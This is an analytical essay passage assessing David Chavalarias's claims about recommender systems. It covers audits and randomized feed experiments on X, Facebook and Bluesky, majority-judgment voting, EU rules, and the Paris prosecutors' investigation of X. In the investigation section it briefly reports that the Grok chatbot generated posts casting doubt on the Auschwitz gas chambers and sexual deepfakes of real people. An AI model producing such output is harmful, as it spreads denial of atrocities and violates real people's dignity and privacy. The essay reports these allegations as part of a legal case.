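For the institute's own audit of Twitter in early 2023, Bouchaud's team recorded the tweets shown to several hundred volunteers and compared them with the posts of the accounts those volunteers followed. The share of negative tweets was 5.8% higher in the feeds than in the posts, equivalent to a Γ of about 1.06. The share of toxic tweets (insults, threats and obscenities) was 48.7% higher, rising from 2.2% of the posts to about 3.3% of the feeds.

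The two values of Γ are not strictly comparable, because the audit's volunteers chose to take part and used desktop computers, and the audit classified sentiment with a different language model. Still, the audit suggests that Twitter promoted insults strongly but promoted negativity in general only slightly, and much less than Neg promoted it in the simulation.

The audit also found that factors other than engagement shaped the real feed. Tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers appeared about twice as often as their share of posts would predict, and tweets with the highest reply rates were almost absent. Per view, toxic tweets received more than twice as many replies and likes as other tweets but 10 to 20% fewer reposts. A feed that maximised replies would therefore favour toxic tweets, while one that maximised reposts, like those in the simulation, might slightly demote them.

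For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked readers to judge tweets from Twitter's ranked feed and from a chronological one. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger (a unit for comparing effects measured on different scales) and 0.24 more hostility towards political opponents. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. The study measured readers' immediate reactions, which included feeling slightly happier as well as angrier.

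The closest real counterpart to the simulation is an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders design feeds. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, the engagement-ranked feed amplified toxic and moralised political posts, and the redesigned feed reduced that amplification without worsening users' experience. Because the researchers wrote the ranking software, they knew exactly what it was designed to maximise.

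Ranking can also favour one political side. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a control group of nearly two million accounts on the old one. In 2022 the company's own researchers, led by Ferenc Huszár, compared the reach of politicians' tweets in each group. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. *Toxic Data* relies on this study for its figure on the amplification of Les Républicains, France's traditional conservative party. The study is strong evidence about reach, since Twitter chose the control group at random, but it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

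### Experiments on political attitudes

Four teams have tested whether feeds change people's minds by altering the feeds of randomly chosen Americans. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X's feed (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025). Stray, Baker and colleagues tried five alternative rankings on three platforms (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

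All four measured affective polarization, meaning dislike of political opponents rather than disagreement with them. The scores in the table come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Platform and period | Users and duration | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 election | Over 20,000 on each platform, three months | None detected |
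| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | 4,965, about seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | 1,256, ten days | Opponents rated 2.1 points warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 points colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, September 2024 to February 2025 | 9,386, six months | Gap between ratings of own and opposing party narrowed by 1.5 points |

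The two experiments that reduced polarization targeted particular content. Piccardi and colleagues had a language model score political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved those that expressed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of the feed, and the "fewer" group saw 91% fewer of them. Removing nearly all of them for a week made people about two points warmer towards their opponents, with a margin of error from almost zero (0.15 points) to about four. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

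Stray and colleagues' result suggests that a small effect can persist for months. They estimate that the effect offsets about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. They changed feeds only on desktop computers, and they expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and influencers would adapt. But they found no significant change in empathy for opponents or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences of the platforms.

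These experiments also complicate the claim that platforms profit from hostility. Stray and colleagues support that claim with a 2022 experiment, described in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), in which a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of 742 users. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. In the longer experiment, the alternative rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes but raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. If X could keep people longer with a less divisive feed, its revenue does not simply depend on hostility.

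### Why the results differ

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Guess and colleagues found that it reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. Any benefit from less uncivil content could have offset harm from more untrustworthy or political content. A browser extension that moves only hostile posts avoids this problem.

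The effect of switching feeds also depends on which feed users start with. Gauthier and colleagues moved some X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others in the opposite direction. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, by 0.12 standard deviations overall, while the views of those who moved off it did not change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The Meta experiment could only test switching the algorithm off, because its participants had already used it for years.

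This is a good explanation, but the people who began on the chronological feed may instead have reacted differently because of their personalities. They had chosen that feed over X's default. They were also older and better educated than the others, and the researchers adjusted for this but could not rule out a difference in personality.

Results also depend on the platform and the year. In 2023, X's algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than its chronological feed, and more from political activists. Instagram's algorithm in 2020 may not have done the same. Results also depend on what researchers ask, since people change their views of current events more easily than their feelings about a party. X's algorithm moved opinions to the right, mostly among Republicans and independents, without making the two sides dislike each other more. This supports Chavalarias's claim that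 a recommender system can shift political views, but not his account of how, in which the feed drives hostile camps apart.

None of these experiments tests the largest claim drawn from the simulation, that ranking reshapes a whole society's network. Each changed the feeds of a few thousand people among millions whose feeds stayed the same. The simulation can change everyone's feed at once, but its network effects depend on the rules its designers chose.

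### The 7.4% rise in hostility to Zelensky

In his interview with Droits & Libertés, Chavalarias said that anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by an average of 7.4% among users exposed to X's recommender system, an increase he called considerable. He did not name the study, but the figure, the subject and the seven-week duration match the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

The researchers found a narrower result among people who had begun on the chronological feed. At the end, 33.4% of those who stayed on that feed held an anti-Zelensky view, compared with 40.9% of those who had switched to the algorithmic feed. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, is 7.4 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms, so "7.4%" understates the relative change. This measures how many people held the view, not how strongly the average user felt it. The researchers compared the two groups after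 seven weeks and did not track a rise within either.

Chavalarias's wording also makes the finding sound more general than it is. Only 24% of the participants had begun on the chronological feed. Among the other 76%, there was less than a one-point difference between those who stayed on the algorithmic feed and those who left it. The 7.4-point figure has a wide margin of error, from 1.8 to 13.0, and all the participants were Americans in the summer of 2023. The experiment is good evidence that X's algorithm turned some users who switched to it from the chronological feed against Zelensky, but it provides no estimate for French users or for X's users as a whole.

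## His proposals for platforms and voting, and the dispute with X

Chavalarias argues that individuals, groups and institutions all have to respond to platforms, because platforms affect whole societies. In his interview with Droits & Libertés, he asks for media education that teaches people how social networks work and how to choose a good one. He also wants networks that don't target their users, and a voting system that is harder to manipulate. In his research and testimony, he makes further demands about what goes into recommender systems and who may inspect them.

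### Inputs and audits

The proposal on inputs comes from his simulation, in which ranking by popularity moved political groups further apart. He and his colleagues suggest that regulators examine the data a recommender system uses and perhaps ban some of it, such as popularity scores. An inspector could apply such a rule without judging any post. Its effect on a real platform is harder to predict. The institute's own audit found that Twitter already gave small accounts about twice their share of the feed in 2023, and a company that lost popularity scores could approximate them from users' past clicks.

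Outsiders could not check such a rule without access to the system. Chavalarias told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that an audit requires the algorithm, its parameters, and a record of its inputs and outputs. He compared the parameters to income tax rates. Someone who knows only that rates vary by bracket can't tell whether the system favours the rich. X has published code at various times, but without the parameters, and researchers do not know whether the code is complete.

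Chavalarias says his institute measured that users' overexposure to toxic content rose from 32% to 49% after Musk bought Twitter. The timing fits his view that Musk's changes to the software caused the rise, but the users and the news also changed, and only X has the data to separate these causes. He has asked X for access and received nothing. German researchers who wanted to study X's data when Musk was supporting the far-right AfD did not receive permission in time.

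### Leaving without losing an audience

People who have spent years building a following on X lose it when they leave, so many stay even if they dislike the service. ISC-PIF's *Research project* compares portability, the ability to move and keep one's contacts, to changing telephone operator without losing one's number and address book. The institute also wants guarantees that users can choose their recommender system from a wide selection or add their own, and that no one can buy the whole network, as Musk bought Twitter.

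Mastodon and Bluesky run on open protocols, public technical rules that any provider may use, as with email. ISC-PIF concedes that Bluesky is so far decentralised only in principle, and one company still hosts most of its accounts. Users who can choose among feeds may also choose a bad one. In the 2024 experiment on Bluesky, the engagement-ranked feed that the researchers installed amplified toxic posts there too.

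Open Portability, the institute's free transfer service, launched in December 2024. A user registers an X account alongside a Mastodon or Bluesky account and uploads the lists of followers and followed accounts that X must supply on request. Suppose Ana follows Ben on X and both have registered. The service finds Ben's X identifier in Ana's list, looks up his Bluesky account and lets her follow him there. If Ben hasn't registered, Ana has to find him herself, though the service can add the connection if he registers later.

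The HelloQuitteX campaign promoted the service and urged people to leave X together on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. When reconnection opened on 7 February, HelloQuitteX (2025) reported that more than 33,000 people had registered, with over 47 million links between them and other accounts. That is about 1,400 links per person, but users could recreate only their links to people who had also registered. The figures do not show how many people reconnected, stayed active on the new network or stopped using X, and no published study appears to have measured this. Even if everyone who registered was French, they would equal only about 0.2% of the country's active Twitter users in 2017.

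By the institute's figures, Bluesky had grown from 10 to 30 million users before reconnection opened, so the service cannot explain that growth. It may have helped some people stay on the new network by giving them accounts to follow. ISC-PIF also wanted data for research. Registrants could donate their lists, which gave the institute a partial map of X when it could no longer collect the data automatically. But people who answer a call to leave X are an unusual sample of its users, and the lists include accounts whose owners never agreed to take part.

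### Majority judgment

Chavalarias considers two-round voting very sensitive to campaigns that divide the electorate and play on emotions. He proposes majority judgment, a method devised by the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, in which voters grade every candidate separately and the candidate with the best median grade wins. The median is the middle grade when all the grades are put in order. Suppose five voters grade three candidates as follows:

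| Voter | Adèle | Bastien | Carole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Reject | Good |
| 2 | Excellent | Reject | Good |
| 3 | Reject | Excellent | Fair |
| 4 | Reject | Excellent | Good |
| 5 | Reject | Poor | Excellent |
| **Median** | **Reject** | **Poor** | **Good** |

Carole wins under majority judgment. In a two-round election, Adèle and Bastien get two votes each in the first round and Carole is eliminated with one, although nobody grades her below Fair. In the runoff, voter 5 prefers Bastien, who wins by three votes to two. If a campaign convinced voter 5 that Bastien was as bad as Adèle, that voter might stay home, and the runoff would end in a tie. Carole would still win under majority judgment after the same change of mind.

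The median also limits what voters gain by exaggerating. If Adèle's two supporters downgrade Carole to Reject, her median falls only to Fair and she still wins. But if Bastien's supporters also downgrade her to Reject, her median falls to Reject and Bastien wins with Poor. Majority judgment therefore protects a broadly acceptable candidate from a split vote, but not from a campaign that makes both rival camps despise her.

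Chavalarias cites Balinski and Laraki's finding that majority judgment is the least manipulable voting method. That finding concerns voters who misstate their opinions for tactical advantage, but he objects that platforms change people's opinions. A voter who has sincerely come to hate a candidate will give her a low grade under any system.

Voting theorists also object that majority judgment can elect someone whom most voters like less than a rival. Suppose five voters grade Denise Excellent, Excellent, Fair, Poor and Poor and, in the same order, grade Éric Good, Good, Good, Reject and Reject. Four of the five prefer Denise, but Éric wins because his median grade is Good and hers is Fair. Defenders can answer that three voters consider Éric at least Good and only two think so of Denise. Which of these majorities should count depends on the purpose of an election, which mathematics can't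 settle.

Majority judgment has had one large political trial in France, the unofficial left-wing "Primaire populaire" of January 2022. Nearly 400,000 people took part and chose Christiane Taubira, but the main left-wing candidates ignored the result, and Taubira failed to get the endorsements she needed to stand. The French constitution requires two rounds for presidential elections, so using majority judgment for them would need an amendment. Parliament could change the system for legislative elections by ordinary law.

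### What EU law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers part of this programme. It places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Every year, these platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and take steps to reduce them. They must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Qualifying researchers can request public data, and those vetted by a national regulator can also get internal data to study systemic risks.

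Chavalarias wants more choice than the law requires. X has a chronological feed, but ISC-PIF calls it "notoriously impractical" and says the great majority of users rely on the ranked one. The seven-week experiment on X suggests another weakness of an opt-out, since switching the algorithm off did not change people's views.

The law is closer to his position on trade secrets. A platform may object to a request for internal data that would expose confidential information, but it must then propose another way to meet the request. The obstacle he describes is therefore mainly a problem of enforcement. Portability has a weaker legal basis than ISC-PIF suggests when it says that the DSA promotes it. EU data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data they have provided, and the Digital Markets Act requires the largest "gatekeeper" companies to make transfers easier, but the European Commission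 decided in 2024 not to designate X as a gatekeeper. Neither law entitles users to take their followers with them.

Chavalarias also opposes targeted political advertising, which now has its own EU rules. Regulation 2024/900, which took full effect in October 2025, requires clear labels on political advertisements and explicit consent for targeting, and forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This removes much of the openly political advertising, but a covert foreign advertiser has no reason to declare that an advertisement is political.

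The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, its first fine under the DSA. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, wrongly attributes the fine to failures against disinformation and hate speech. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last finding supports Chavalarias's complaint about access. He told the deputies three months later that EU fines had been far smaller than what companies gained by breaking the law. By then the Commission had opened an investigation into Grok and widened an existing one into X's recommender system. The December decision made no finding about how X's ranking affects public opinion.

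### Free expression and uncertain benefits

Opponents of such rules argue that a state that controls how posts are ranked also controls which opinions people hear. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform's curation of its feed can be protected expression, though it left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Chavalarias told the deputies that a bias towards making everything look fine would be as wrong as one towards bad news. He wants a feed that reflects what the followed accounts post. Requiring this would leave people free to post what they like, but it would restrict how a company may arrange its product, and a government could abuse a vague power to correct "bias". A ban on specific ranking inputs, or a right for users to choose their own ranking, would leave officials less discretion.

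No one has shown that his proposed remedies work. In his testimony, he cited the experiment on X as evidence that an algorithm can change the opinions of 5 to 7% of voters, and up to 15% of independents. He compared these figures with the gap between Kamala Harris and Trump in the popular vote. But the experiment measured opinions on current issues, not votes, and it didn't test a ban on popularity scores or a move to Mastodon. Open networks may deepen division if people with similar politics leave X together. ISC-PIF itself lists as open questions whether decentralised networks favour pluralism or polarization, and whether a choice of algorithms will be enough to reduce the negativity it measured on X.

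### The French investigation of X

On 12 January 2025, eight days before the date set for leaving X, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutors' office received two complaints about the platform's algorithm. According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), one came from Éric Bothorel, a centrist member of parliament, who complained of a narrower range of voices, unexplained changes to the algorithm and Musk's personal interventions. The other came from a cybersecurity director in the public administration, who said a major change to the algorithm had produced a surge of hateful content meant to skew democratic debate.

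According to Gizmodo's *France Suspects Elon Musk's X Is Algorithmically Biased*, the legal theory treats secretly manipulating a platform's algorithm as a breach of Article 323-2 of the penal code, which punishes anyone who distorts the operation of a data-processing system. Prosecutors had previously used the provision against data theft and hacking. Applying it to a company that changes its own software would extend it considerably.

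The Paris prosecutors' office (Parquet de Paris, 2025) announced on 11 July that it had asked the gendarmerie to investigate X and people connected with it. It based the decision on its own checks, information from public institutions and "contributions" from French researchers, whom it did not name.

X replied on 21 July. It called the investigation politically motivated and suggested that the outcome was predetermined. It denied manipulating its algorithm and refused to hand over the algorithm or real-time data on users' posts. It said the authorities meant to give this material to two experts it considered biased, Chavalarias and his colleague Maziyar Panahi. X said that Chavalarias ran a campaign called "Escape X", evidently HelloQuitteX, and that he and Panahi had worked on research openly hostile to the platform, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's X says French probe into algorithm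 is politically motivated* (2025).

Panahi denied any involvement. He told Reuters that X had named him by mistake because of his earlier work with Chavalarias, and that none of their projects had any hostile intent towards X (Belanger, 2025, *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe*). He threatened to sue for defamation if the error led to hate speech against him. Profit's *Paris officials clarify probe focuses on Musk's X algorithm, not personal information* (2025) adds that Chavalarias did not comment and that prosecutors said they were not seeking private user data.

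It is not known whether Chavalarias was ever appointed as an expert, and only X appears to have claimed that he was. Neither the July announcement nor the prosecutors' statement of May 2026 names any researcher. He may have been among those who gave prosecutors information before July, but that would not make him their expert. X also withheld the data that an expert would have examined.

The case then grew beyond the algorithm. In November 2025, prosecutors began examining Grok posts that cast doubt on the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, and in January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes of real people that Grok had generated. On 3 February, they searched X's Paris offices with Europol present. X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and Musk called it a political attack. He and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino did not attend voluntary interviews on 20 April.

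On 6 May, prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed nine suspected offences, including complicity in the possession of child sexual abuse images and denial of crimes against humanity. It asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that precedes any decision to hold a trial. The list still includes distorting a data-processing system, but not foreign interference, which was the suspicion behind the original complaints. Chavalarias's research concerns the algorithm and has little to do with the offences involving images, so doubts about his impartiality would leave much of the case unaffected.

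In August, Godard's *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (2026) relayed unconfirmed press reports that magistrates might treat X as a co-author of its users' offences rather than a mere host, which could in theory lead to a ban in France. Noude reported that in a book due out on 2 September, Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, then accused Musk of harassing European leaders online and warned of interference in the 2027 election, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). Brousse's book and Barrot's speech make X's accusation that the case is political easier to believe, though they do not prove it.

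### Can a campaigner study X?

X was right that Chavalarias had campaigned against it. He says he helped launch HelloQuitteX, and ISC-PIF itself invited journalists to the initiative's presentation (*19/12 Press Conference*, 2024). According to ISC-PIF's *Note d'information sur la protection des données* (2025), he is responsible for the data that Open Portability collects, and the service passes e-mail addresses to the association On est Prêt ("We are ready") if users consent. ISC-PIF says the research depends heavily on the service's visibility among X users, which the association and the HelloQuitteX collective helped provide. The campaign also told people that other networks were better suited to democratic debate while the institute was still setting out to study whether they were.

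In his defence, much of his research, including the 2017 election study and *Toxic Data*, predates Musk's purchase of Twitter. Researchers outside the campaign, including Twitter's own, have also found that the platform's ranking favours some kinds of political content. A scientist who concludes that a product is harmful may reasonably tell people to stop using it. X also has a commercial interest in the dispute, and it closed the free access that would have let others check his results.

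That closure makes his impartiality matter more. Readers can judge a published study by its methods, whoever wrote it, if other teams can repeat it, but Schuh points out that this is no longer easy with Twitter data. An expert in a criminal case would work on confidential material that even fewer people could check, so a court would do better to appoint someone who had not urged the public to leave X. In his own research, the conflict is sharpest in the planned comparison of X with Bluesky and Mastodon, because he has already recommended one side. He could largely answer the objection by publishing the criteria in advance and giving the anonymised data to a team outside the campaign.
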